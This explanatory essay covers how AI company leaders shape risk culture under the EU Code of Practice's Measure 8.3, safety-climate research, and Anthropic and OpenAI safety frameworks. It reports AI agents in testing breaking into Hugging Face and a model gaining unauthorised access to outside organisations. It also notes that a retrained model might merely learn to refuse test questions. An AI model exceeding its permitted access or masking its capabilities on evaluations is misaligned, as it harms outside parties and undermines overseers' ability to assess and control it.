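# How leaders of AI companies shape risk culture

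## What is a healthy risk culture, and what do the rules ask of leaders?

Risk culture, which some industries call safety culture, is the set of shared habits and expectations that determine how people in an organisation notice, discuss and act on risk. It matters for the companies that build the most capable AI models because they must judge whether a model could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by breaking into other companies' computers, while they race to train and sell it. In October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, said she saw a clear danger that companies would release products without testing them enough, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

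EU law calls a risk of large-scale harm "systemic" if it is specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models (general-purpose models can do many different tasks). The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic computer calculations. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the detailed rules wrote that they had only about 5 to 15 companies in mind. They warned that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years, and that it would then no longer single out the most advanced ones.

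The European Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies may sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a company that signs must have a safety framework, which is a written policy that sets out how it assesses severe risks from its models, what level of risk it accepts and what it does when a model exceeds that level. In Measure 8.3, the company also promises to promote a healthy risk culture, starting with the "tone from the top", meaning what senior leaders signal about risk by what they say, fund, reward and tolerate.

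### One model from training to release

A hypothetical company begins training a model in January, and its chief executive has promised customers a launch in June. The company takes the model through the steps that *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out for signatories.

While a model is training, staff test it briefly at trigger points set in advance in the framework, such as a date or an amount of computing power used. Before release they carry out a full assessment. They identify the systemic risks, analyse each one by testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Nobody knows beforehand how many rounds this will take, but the launch date is already set. If the chief executive has chosen June and the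 first round ends badly in the middle of May, staff have time for one more round at best. The chief executive has then influenced the assessment by choosing the date, even without expressing a view on risk.

The company's risk assessors (the staff who test models or judge their risk) also depend on leaders for colleagues and computing power, and how much they get affects what they find. A model seldom shows its full abilities at the first request, so testers have to draw them out with better instructions, extra tools or further training, which specialists call elicitation. A small team in a hurry will draw out less, and a dangerous model may then look harmless.

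Companies also set the threshold. The measure on acceptance gives no figure for the risk tiers or for the safety margin, which signatories must apply to allow for weak testing and for safeguards that fail. It requires that tiers be measurable, that the margin be appropriate, and that the company justify in its framework how it uses them. Suppose the framework places the next risk tier for hacking at 50 solved attacks out of 100, and the model solves 43. With a margin of ten, the company has to treat the tier as reached, since 43 is above 40. With a margin of five it does not, since 43 is below 45.

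Leaders can also make exceptions. They may amend the framework, provided that a changelog records how and why. They may classify the new model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model, which reduces several duties, including the duty to give outside evaluators access after launch. Or they may override an assessor by proceeding against the assessor's finding or advice. At least once a year after launch, the company must review its own conduct and record any departures from the framework and the reasons for them.

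Signatories may launch a model only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. If they have not, they must hold the model back, restrict it or recall it, as the case requires, and assess it again once they have added safeguards. A company can also stage the release, starting with vetted users and widening access as it learns how people use the model. Before the launch, it must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these rules. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable, name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how the company decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. It must also describe the resources that internal testers had, which gives the regulator at least some view of choices made months earlier.

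### Where risk arises and who sees it

The senior leaders who decide these matters rarely work with the model. Researchers choose the training data and methods that give it its abilities. Engineers build the sealed-off environments where it is tested, and assessors read the records of what it did there. Under Measure 8.1 of the Code, executives hand responsibility down to the managers of particular research areas or products, so several layers of management may lie between a test record and the person who sets the launch date. Somebody at each layer shortens the account, until thousands of pages of records become a score and then a line in a summary. An engineer's suspicion that the test environment isn't fully sealed may not fit in either. It reaches senior leaders only if the engineer voices it and each manager in between passes it on.

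Samwald and colleagues give a related reason for making companies keep records before anything has gone wrong. Information about what led up to a serious incident is often scattered, and some of it may be gone by the time the company learns of the incident.

Events in the summer of 2026 fit this account. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that during tests at OpenAI, more than 700 AI agents, programs that pursue a task on their own, took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that November that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases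 from the press. This is a politician's summary without details, and it proves little about the culture of either company. But it does point to a limit on what orders from above can achieve, because leaders cannot decide on a risk that nobody has reported.

The same limit applies to near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Under the Code, a near miss can oblige a company to reassess its framework. In practice, that depends on an engineer thinking the near miss is worth the trouble of writing up, and most of what leaders can do about risk culture is influence whether engineers write these reports.

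### Measure 8.3 and its seven indicators

The duty is one sentence long. Signatories commit to promoting a healthy risk culture and to taking appropriate measures so that the people responsible for managing systemic risks "take a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk". The chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" and "near miss" but not "risk culture", "reasoned" or "balanced".

"Reasoned" means that a decision should rest on stated grounds that other people can examine, which fits the duty to justify in the Model Report why the risk is acceptable. "Balanced" probably describes how the risk should be judged. Assessors should neither play a danger down to please the team that wants to launch nor exaggerate it, and their effort should be in proportion to the danger. A leader under commercial pressure might instead read "balanced" as permission to weigh safety against revenue, but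 two other provisions count against that reading. In the recitals, signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and Measure 4.2 bars the release of a model whose risk is unacceptable, however much it would earn.

Seven examples of indicators of a healthy risk culture follow in the measure:

- Leaders set the tone from the top, for instance by clearly communicating the safety framework to staff.
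- The company allows clear communication about decisions on systemic risk, and allows challenge. A challenge is an objection by staff to such a decision, made to someone who can change it.
- Staff who assess or mitigate systemic risk have incentives and enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking and to encourage unbiased assessment.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework.
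- Staff actively use internal reporting channels, which are routes, often anonymous, for reporting a risk or a breach outside their line of management, and the company acts appropriately on the reports.
- The company informs workers every year of its whistleblower protection policy and keeps the policy easy to find.
- The company does not retaliate, whether by dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad appraisals or a hostile workplace, against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that the person has reasonable grounds to believe.

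Most of these indicators describe what leaders do or refrain from doing. Only the survey findings and the use of reporting channels describe how staff respond. A chief executive can present the framework at a staff meeting every quarter, and so meet the first indicator on paper, even if the company's assessors have learned to keep quiet. Such a company lacks psychological safety, the shared belief in a team that nobody will punish or humiliate a person for speaking up. Good attendance at the presentations would not reveal this problem, but a survey might if staff answered it honestly.

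The wording on independence is also loose. The glossary's strict definition for outside evaluators says they may have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and must reach their conclusions free from its control. The only wording for staff inside the company is "sufficient independence". Employees cannot be financially independent of their employer, so a weaker standard is unavoidable. For a risk assessor on staff, independence has to mean freedom from the authority, targets and rewards of the people whose work they assess. The company initially decides how much of that freedom is sufficient.

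Nor does the ban on retaliation reach as far as it may seem to at first. It concerns information that goes to the authorities. An assessor who objects in a launch meeting and then gets a poor appraisal falls outside it, and has to rely on the indicator about challenge, which contains nothing on reprisals. (EU whistleblower law applies separately, whatever a company does under Measure 8.3.)

None of the seven indicators in Measure 8.3 is compulsory. They are examples joined by "and/or", so a company may meet only some of them or point to other evidence. A company that runs no survey, for instance, has not broken its promise for that reason alone, though every signatory to which the chapter applies is still bound by the promise to promote a healthy culture. Under Measure 8.1, which covers who is responsible for what, a company that adheres to every item on the list, as appropriate for the risks,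 is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. Measure 8.3 offers no such presumption, so even a company with all seven indicators in place cannot be certain that it has done enough.

There is a case for drafting the measure this way, because companies differ and a fixed checklist tends to encourage box-ticking. The drawback is that a company may choose the indicators that are easiest to meet, such as an annual notice about the whistleblower policy, and pass over those that could reveal problems. Companies must also keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions that form part of risk assessment and mitigation, and produce them as evidence when the AI Office requests it, which limits this problem. An official could use that evidence to start investigating how a company had handled its assessors' objections, though it would be hard to prove a breach of such an open-ended duty.

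### A voluntary code and a binding law

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. No company has to sign it, but the AI Act binds every provider of a model with systemic risk on the EU market. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, but it does not mention culture. One accepted way for a company to show that it meets these duties is to follow the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which includes Measure 8.3.

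The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that signing the Code means less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance by other methods. The Commission has also said that, for signatories, it will focus its enforcement on monitoring adherence to the Code. However, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's statement of objectives. Measure 8.3 therefore has indirect force. A fine would have to be based on the Act, but officials will first check whether a signatory has followed the Code.

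Providers have had to meet the duties since 2 August 2025, but they have until 2 August 2027 for models released before the duties took effect (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by evaluating models, restricting access to the market and imposing fines (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, which sets out the rules of procedure for evaluations and fines, entered into force on 10 August 2026.

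Kroet (2025) reported in August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's list of September 2026 has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms, and the safety chapter probably does not apply to them at present, since its drafters had 5 to 15 companies in mind. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has accepted Measure 8.3 but deals with copyright and transparency in its own way. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. These companies must still satisfy Article 55 if their models carry systemic risk and are on the EU market, but they have made no promise to the Commission about culture.

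### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The AI Office asked providers of the most advanced models about security, evaluation by outside experts and monitoring after release. In a separate set of requests, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and summaries of training data.

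The summer's break-ins then drew most of the attention. On 9 October the European Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. Five days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin, who relays the Euronews report but has not verified it, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

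Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases, since the models were still being tested and the Act exempts research. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official's reply that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The answer matters for risk culture because many of the choices that shape an assessment are made before release. Signatories have promised to manage risk throughout a model's life, including development. If the official is right, the Commission would enforce the law before release only after a model had escaped the test environment, and on the lawyers' reading it might not enforce it even then.

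On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had corrected their practices, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow. On 16 November the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Mätzler reviewed the first requests on 2 December.

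None of these accounts mentions Measure 8.3 or risk culture, and none reports a fine. The requests may go further than their public summaries. The question about corrected practices comes closest to risk culture, since a full answer would have to cover what engineers noticed, whom they told and what their managers did about it. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool, through which employees can give it their own version of events.

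## Do leaders change how safely an organisation works?

Measure 8.3 rests on the assumption that senior leaders' conduct affects how carefully staff handle risk. Organisational psychologists have tested versions of this assumption for decades, mostly in factories and other workplaces where injuries are common. They have fairly good evidence that direct supervisors influence everyday behaviour, but weaker evidence that they influence accidents. There is little evidence about chief executives and almost none about rare disasters, which are the main focus of the Code.

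The claim that leaders affect how safely an organisation works depends on several steps. A leader does something, such as postponing a launch so that testers can finish. Staff infer from this what the company rewards and change their behaviour accordingly, for instance by writing up an odd test result they would otherwise have ignored. The company then has fewer accidents. If any of these steps fails, a leader can set a good example without making anyone safer.

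Psychologists use the term "safety climate" for what staff believe about safety in their organisation, and they measure it with questionnaires. In an influential 1980 definition, recounted by Griffin and Curcuruto, Dov Zohar of the Technion in Israel described it as workers' overall picture of safety where they work. Safety climate is narrower than risk culture, which also includes staff's habits.

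### How staff work out what leaders want

Nearly every company tells its staff that safety matters and also tells them to meet deadlines. Zohar argues that when the two conflict, staff learn which matters more by watching which one their supervisor puts first. If a supervisor skips a check to get a late order out, the group concludes that speed comes first, whatever the company has told them. Zohar and his colleague Gil Luria therefore ask about pressure in the climate questionnaire that they describe in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (2003). One item is whether the supervisor wants people to work faster, rather than by the rules, when pressure builds up.

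In the hypothetical company with a June launch, the chief executive may have given a good speech about the safety framework in February. Staff would learn more in mid-May, when the first round of tests had gone badly and someone had to decide whether to delay the launch.

Some evidence supports this account. In *Climate as a social-cognitive construction of supervisory safety practices* (2004), Zohar and Luria found that groups had a better safety climate when their supervisors habitually gave priority to safety in typical situations. How simple the supervisors' habits were, and how much they varied between situations, predicted how much group members agreed with one another. The study measured everything at one time, so it cannot rule out that careful groups made their supervisors more careful.

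Senior leaders depend on these supervisors. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, compared 36 manufacturing plants and the work groups inside them. A plant's safety climate broadly matched that of its groups, but it affected safe behaviour only through the group's climate. Groups within the same company also differed, because supervisors had discretion in applying formal procedures. If AI companies are similar, a chief executive's message about safety will influence some teams more than others, depending on who leads them.

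### Experiments with supervisors

Workers often skip precautions even when they would be the ones to get hurt. Zohar and Luria explain this by timing. Earplugs are immediately uncomfortable and an extra check immediately slows the work, whereas the benefit of taking care is only that no one gets hurt. A supervisor who notices whether workers take precautions can praise or reprimand them the same day.

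Zohar (2002), in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, tried to get supervisors to talk with workers about safety more often. At a metal-processing plant, interviewers repeatedly asked workers to describe their latest exchange with their supervisor, and the researchers calculated how often safety came up. Each supervisor received the figure weekly. Their section managers also received it and used it to make clear that safety was a high priority. In the 18 groups that took part, the share of exchanges about safety rose from 9% to 58%. Minor injuries fell, and earplug use and safety climate scores improved, while the 18 comparison groups did not change.

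Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to testing the whole chain, because it has comparison groups and counts injuries. But it covers only one plant, and the supervisors got feedback and pressure from their own bosses at the same time, so nobody can tell which of the two caused the change.

Zohar and Luria then took a similar programme to an oil refinery (121 workers and 13 supervisors), a factory for pasta and baked goods (248 and 23) and a dairy (187 and 13). After two months of measurement, supervisors received feedback every two weeks for three months, and the researchers then measured for another four months. Workers filled in short forms about any exchange with their supervisor in the previous two hours. Trained observers visited twice a week and counted unsafe acts from a list that safety officers and line managers had drawn up. Senior managers received summaries, with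 productivity figures to show that the talk about safety was not reducing output.

In the refinery's main section, the share of exchanges about safety rose from about 35% to 50% by the end of the feedback, and to about 70% four months later. The rate of unsafe behaviour fell from about 20% to almost nothing. The food factory started from a better position because a multinational with a strong interest in safety had recently become its majority shareholder. Its share of exchanges about safety rose from 54% to 68%, and unsafe behaviour fell from 16% to almost nothing. At the dairy, the share rose from 15% to nearly 50%, but the rate of unsafe behaviour was still nearly 30% at the end.

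Dairy workers were especially slow to stop jamming doors open, because closing a door behind a forklift truck means stopping twice. The dairy's general manager had also asked the researchers to include quality in the feedback. Over the months, supervisors talked more about both quality and safety, but always more about quality, and workers' behaviour also improved more on quality than on safety. This fits Zohar's view that staff can tell which goal ranks higher even when leaders promote both.

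The refinery's example suggests that a leader's concern is not enough on its own. A fire there could have become a catastrophe, because a large oil storage farm and several chemical plants stood nearby. The refinery's top managers were keenly aware of this, and had already tried to change workers' behaviour without lasting success.

These three interventions had no comparison groups, and Zohar and Luria did not measure injuries. They report correlations from −.57 to −.91 between unsafe acts and supervisors' talk about safety. The size of these correlations is little evidence of an effect, because two figures that both move steadily over the same months will correlate strongly whether or not one affects the other.

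Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, used a stronger design, a randomised trial. Supervisors in one group received just two individual feedback sessions, based on what seven to nine of their workers had reported about the supervisor's recent messages, while control supervisors received none. In conference slides that appear to describe the same trial, Zohar (2014) gives 14 groups in each condition and concludes that supervisors' messages can be used to improve safety climate. Two safety experts audited the groups without knowing which had received feedback. The results call for some caution because Zohar marks one, on safety behaviour, as contrary to expectations and attributes it to the project's method.

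There are few trials of this kind. Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018), in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, knew of only "a handful of studies", most of them aimed at how supervisors deal with staff. None of the trials described above changed what a chief executive did while leaving the supervisors alone. Zohar and Luria argue that supervisors will slip back unless managers higher up keep safety a priority under pressure. That is plausible, but they did not test the programme without such backing.

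### What the pooled studies add

Far more researchers have measured climate or leadership alongside safety and looked for a correlation. Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, combined 90 such studies. They follow a common convention of calling a correlation weak between .1 and .3, moderate between .3 and .5, and strong above .5. A minus sign means accidents fall as climate or leadership improves.

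| | Correlation with safe behaviour | Correlation with accidents and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Safety climate, as individuals see it | .49 | −.14 |
| Safety climate, as a group shares it | .51 | −.39 |
| Quality of leadership in general | .31 | −.16 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. This is about 15% for group climate and accidents, and about 2% for an individual's own view of the climate and accidents. These figures come from average correlations, which can vary widely between settings. For group climate and safe behaviour, Christian and colleagues estimate a correlation between .23 and .79 in most settings.

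"Leadership" in the table means how well managers lead in general, such as whether they inspire people or get on with them. It correlates less with safe behaviour than climate does, so an admired leader may still run an unsafe operation. Among the components of group climate, practices for selecting, training and rewarding staff had the strongest correlation with accidents (−.46), compared with −.36 for management's perceived commitment to safety. Work pressure was associated with more accidents (.33). The estimates for these components come from small samples, but they suggest that incentives and deadlines may matter for safety. Researchers have also studied both in banks.

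Climate correlated more closely with voluntary safety behaviour (.59) than with obedience to mandatory rules (.48 for individuals and .40 for groups), although the margins of error overlap. Voluntary behaviour includes whistle-blowing and speaking up. If the difference is real, it is encouraging for AI companies, whose leaders depend on engineers to report problems that no rule mentions.

*Safety leadership* (Clarke, 2013) pooled studies of two leadership styles. Active transactional leaders monitor the work, reward people who meet expectations and step in before a problem becomes serious. Transformational leaders inspire and motivate staff. Clarke found that active transactional leadership was important for compliance with rules, while transformational leadership was associated mainly with voluntary participation in safety. Staff's perceptions of the safety climate accounted for all of leadership's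 effect on participation and part of its effect on compliance, as we would expect if leaders influence staff's behaviour through staff's beliefs.

Clarke concludes that combining the two styles is best. In an AI company, compliance would mean running every test the framework requires, and participation would include reporting an anomaly that no test was designed to detect. If a chief executive inspires employees but never checks whether the tests were run, employees may contribute plenty of good ideas but leave the assessment incomplete.

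### Why the correlations may mislead

Many of these figures come from questionnaires in which the same person rates both the company and their own conduct. Someone who likes their job may rate both highly, which produces a correlation unrelated to safety. In Christian and colleagues' data, 92% of the individual-level safety measures were self-reported.

For groups, however, only 32% were self-reports, and most of the rest came from records or outside observers. The group-level link between climate and safe behaviour was, if anything, stronger in records (.69) than in self-reports (.59). Among individuals, climate also correlated slightly more strongly with accidents in medical and official records (−.20) than with accidents workers reported themselves (−.13). Self-reporting is therefore a serious problem for the findings on individual behaviour, but it probably does not explain the link between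 climate and accidents.

Reverse causation, in which injuries worsen the safety climate, is harder to dismiss. After a colleague loses a finger, people will think less of the company's attention to safety even if its leaders have changed nothing. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated the studies by whether the injuries came before or after climate was measured. For groups, past injuries predicted a poor climate (−.29) slightly better than a poor climate predicted later injuries (−.24).

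The samples were small and the margins of error overlap, so the ranking means little. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke found the opposite, though it mixed individuals with groups. Causation probably runs both ways. The figures for individuals are almost no evidence of leaders' influence on accidents, because Beus and colleagues found 32 samples that counted injuries from before the survey and only one study that counted injuries from after it.

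Injury counts are also unreliable. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that up to two thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or losing a bonus. A bullying manager can therefore have a low injury count. A low number of reported near misses at an AI company would be just as ambiguous. The literature on safety leadership also shows signs of publication bias, meaning that studies that find an effect are more likely to be published.

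For AI, though, the biggest limitation is the kind of harm these researchers studied. They counted cuts and slips because such injuries are frequent enough to analyse, but disasters often have other causes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that a disaster can result when every component works as intended but the components interact in a way nobody foresaw. Precautions such as wearing earplugs don't prevent that. The refinery is a partial exception, because observers there checked whether workers grounded electrical equipment and used spark-free tools, which directly affects the risk of a major fire. Even so, the improvement was in precautions, and observing one refinery for less than a year cannot show whether major fires became less likely.

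### Can a company install a safety culture?

Kroll and colleagues, one of whom works at Google Research, object to treating culture as a component that a company can add. They share the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers regard culture as something like an operating system to install and run. In their view, a culture grows out of an organisation's history and how power is distributed within it. Culture affects which actions people regard as legitimate, such as a junior pilot overruling a senior one, but people still have to take those actions. Whether the junior pilot's decision stands depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

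Kroll and colleagues illustrate this with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after its launch in 1986. A few engineers had warned repeatedly that launching in the cold raised the risk of failure. They were able to speak, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. Kroll and colleagues are equally sceptical of paperwork. Documents can help people think through a risk, but writing them can also become a ritual, and having many irrelevant documents may be worse than having none.

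Others put culture first, arguing that every other safety measure becomes box-ticking in a company whose people do not care about safety. Companies have committed fraud despite being audited, and car makers have cheated on emissions tests. Where people do care about safety, audits and standards help them act on it.

The two positions are mostly compatible. Kroll and colleagues agree that documents achieve little outside a working practice, and the other side need not claim that a company can buy a ready-made culture. They still disagree about whether leaders can deliberately make people care, and the experiments with supervisors offer some evidence on this.

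Zohar and Luria ran much the same programme in three plants and got different results. The dairy ended up well behind the others. It had only recently hired a safety officer, and its managers put less pressure on supervisors. Kroll and colleagues would expect this difference, since a programme that acted like a component should work about equally well wherever it is installed. Still, behaviour improved in all three plants. Staff's beliefs also improved in the refinery, the only plant where the researchers measured climate. The programme changed what supervisors heard from their own bosses every two weeks, without trying to teach values, and workers drew their conclusions from that change.

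Kroll and colleagues also describe a deliberate change of this sort in the software industry. Large technology companies employ site reliability engineers, whose job is to keep online services running. Management agrees with them in advance how much a service may fail, called its error budget. If a service exceeds the limit, new features have to wait. Managers can often override the rule, but the companies deliberately make this difficult and require a review afterwards.

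Kroll and colleagues say the arrangement works because leaders commit themselves before the pressure to launch arises. An AI company's leaders could do the same by deciding in January what they will do if testing conflicts with the launch date in May. That would probably improve the company's culture more than a training programme about values.

### What may not carry over to AI companies

Engineers at an AI company probably interpret their bosses' behaviour much as refinery workers do, so the step from leaders' conduct to staff's beliefs is likely to hold there too. The later steps are more doubtful.

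Zohar could count minor injuries because a metal plant has plenty of them. The harms the Code is meant to prevent are rare or have not happened yet, and they would fall mostly on people outside the company. An engineer who skips a precaution may never see the result, let alone suffer from it. In any industry, people feel the burden of a precaution immediately and don't see its benefit, and this imbalance should be worse in AI.

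Leaders also lack a measure for judging their own efforts. They could count proxies, such as reported faults in test environments or assessments that testers finished before the deadline, but no one knows whether better figures on these would mean a lower risk of catastrophe.

AI researchers also disagree about which dangers are real. Kroll and colleagues regard talk of existential risk from future AI as a distraction from harms in systems already in use, while many people who work on AI safety see that risk as the main reason for caution. In each of the three plants, safety officers and managers could agree on a list of at most seven behaviours per work group, because the purpose of earplugs and clean floors is well understood. A similar panel at an AI company would struggle to agree. In Christian and colleagues' data, knowing how to work safely correlated more closely with safe behaviour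 (.61) than anything else they examined. AI companies have less settled knowledge of this kind to teach, and checklists work best for hazards that people already understand.

AI companies also change much faster than the plants Zohar and Luria studied. The researchers followed those plants for four months after the feedback ended, and took the lasting improvement as a sign that managers had redefined the supervisor's job. In four months, an AI company may launch a new model and reorganise the teams that test it. Beus and colleagues found that safety climate predicted injuries less well over longer periods, and suggested new technology and changed procedures as possible reasons. Habits that AI staff bring with them may further slow leaders' efforts to improve safety. Many come from universities, where few researchers have to consider whether their own work is dangerous, or from start-ups that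 prize speed.

Kroll and colleagues would accept some of these differences but deny that AI is a special case. They argue that the usual preconditions of disaster, such as constant haste and the suppression of bad news, are as common in technology companies as in older industries. One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department found in a stress test that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings, and responded by changing assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed in a run by depositors. An AI company that loosened its risk thresholds after a bad test result would be making much the same mistake, and an outsider could recognise it without understanding how the AI model works.

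## How can leaders make a safety framework known and usable?

Leaders who decide in advance how to treat a bad test result depend on other people to carry out that decision. The engineer who first sees the result has to recognise that it matters and know whom to tell. A published safety framework is a poor way to teach this, because companies write it largely for regulators and the public. Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was 21 pages long in July 2026, and much of it deals with what the whole industry ought to do and what Anthropic will publish.

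Employees need much less than that. They need to know which results on their own team's tests trigger action, who decides what happens next, and what to do until that person decides. If a colleague tells them that an exception applies, they should be able to look up who granted it and why. If they think the decision is wrong, they need someone besides their manager to raise it with.

Anthropic's policy puts a staff member, the responsible scaling officer, in charge of carrying it out and interpreting it. The officer and the chief executive decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for training and release. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, either to the officer or to an executive who does not work under the officer.

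The triggers are harder to follow, and a newly hired engineer can hardly apply one that Anthropic is still working out. That trigger concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. After Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, readers were unsure whether the threshold meant that AI had doubled the pace of AI progress or doubled researchers' productivity, according to the company's log of updates (Anthropic, 2026). In April Anthropic specified the pace of progress. It revised the threshold again in July, conceding that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

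### One clause translated for three jobs

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks, reproduces the rules for both. Before OpenAI releases a model that reaches High, it must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

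A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity in two ways. It may be able to find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. Or, given only a general goal, it may be able to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This wording may therefore change, but leaders will have to translate any new version in the same way.

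A training lead cannot act on the clause as it stands, because it does not settle how many systems are "many" or which ones count as well defended. Suppose the hypothetical company with the June launch has adopted OpenAI's clause and made it measurable. Its assessors let the model try 100 attacks on copies of well-defended systems. The company treats 50 successes as Critical and, with its safety margin of ten, acts from 40. As at Anthropic, the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer decide. The instructions might then look like this:

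| | Acts when | Does at once | Leaves to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training lead | Any version of the model scores 40 or more, even one the company will never sell | Stops training the model and using it internally until the security team confirms that the safeguards are in place | Judging whether the score is a fluke |
| Risk assessor | The score reaches 40, or the tests were too weak to rule that out | Sends the score, and what the tests left out, to both decision-makers the same day | Deciding about the launch |
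| Product manager | The assessor reports that the trigger applies | Halts the launch and tells sales staff not to promise a new date | Granting exceptions |

Only the two decision-makers, acting jointly, can grant an exception, and they record their reasons where all staff can read them. Anyone who objects can go to either of them or, if the objection concerns the decision-makers' own conduct, to a named member of the board.

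Suppose a late test gives a score of 43 on the Saturday before a Monday launch. The clause covers development too, so the training lead stops internal use of the model and preserves the tested version with its logs. The lead has to do this even though the main training run finished weeks ago and the result may seem like the launch team's problem. Retraining the model on Sunday until it scores 35 would not fix the problem unless the assessor confirmed that the model had lost the ability, since it might only have learned to refuse the test questions.

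The assessor writes a page with the score, the margin and the methods they had no time to try, and sends it directly to both decision-makers. Checking the test for faults is reasonable, but the halt stays in force during the check. If a second run gives a score of 38, the assessor reports both scores.

The product manager sends customers the delay notice that the company drafted in May for this situation, and he does not call the assessor to ask whether the figure of 43 could be 39. He may propose releasing to only vetted users on Monday, which the decision-makers can consider after the assessor examines that version's risk.

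The chief executive and the officer have few good options. The Model Report they meant to send to the AI Office justifies the launch with older results. They are unlikely to add safeguards, test them and rewrite the report by Monday. They could cut the safety margin to five so that 43 no longer counts, but that would repeat Silicon Valley Bank's mistake.

Real results are seldom as clear as 43. After preliminary tests of its Astra model, OpenAI announced only that it could not rule out the Critical level. Staff need a rule for such doubts, so the assessor's instructions in the table cover weak tests. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that level of capability with confidence. When it launched the previous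 model, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. This trigger is much easier to apply than the threshold because staff can usually tell whether a new model is clearly more capable than the last one.

### Boeing's staff and their safety procedures

Boeing had many safety documents when an expert panel examined whether its staff could use them. Congress had required the panel to review the company's safety culture after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. The panel first met in March 2023, and its February 2024 findings are in *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a report from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. Panel members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by the company and two unions. They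 also held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA employees, from line workers to a member of Boeing's board.

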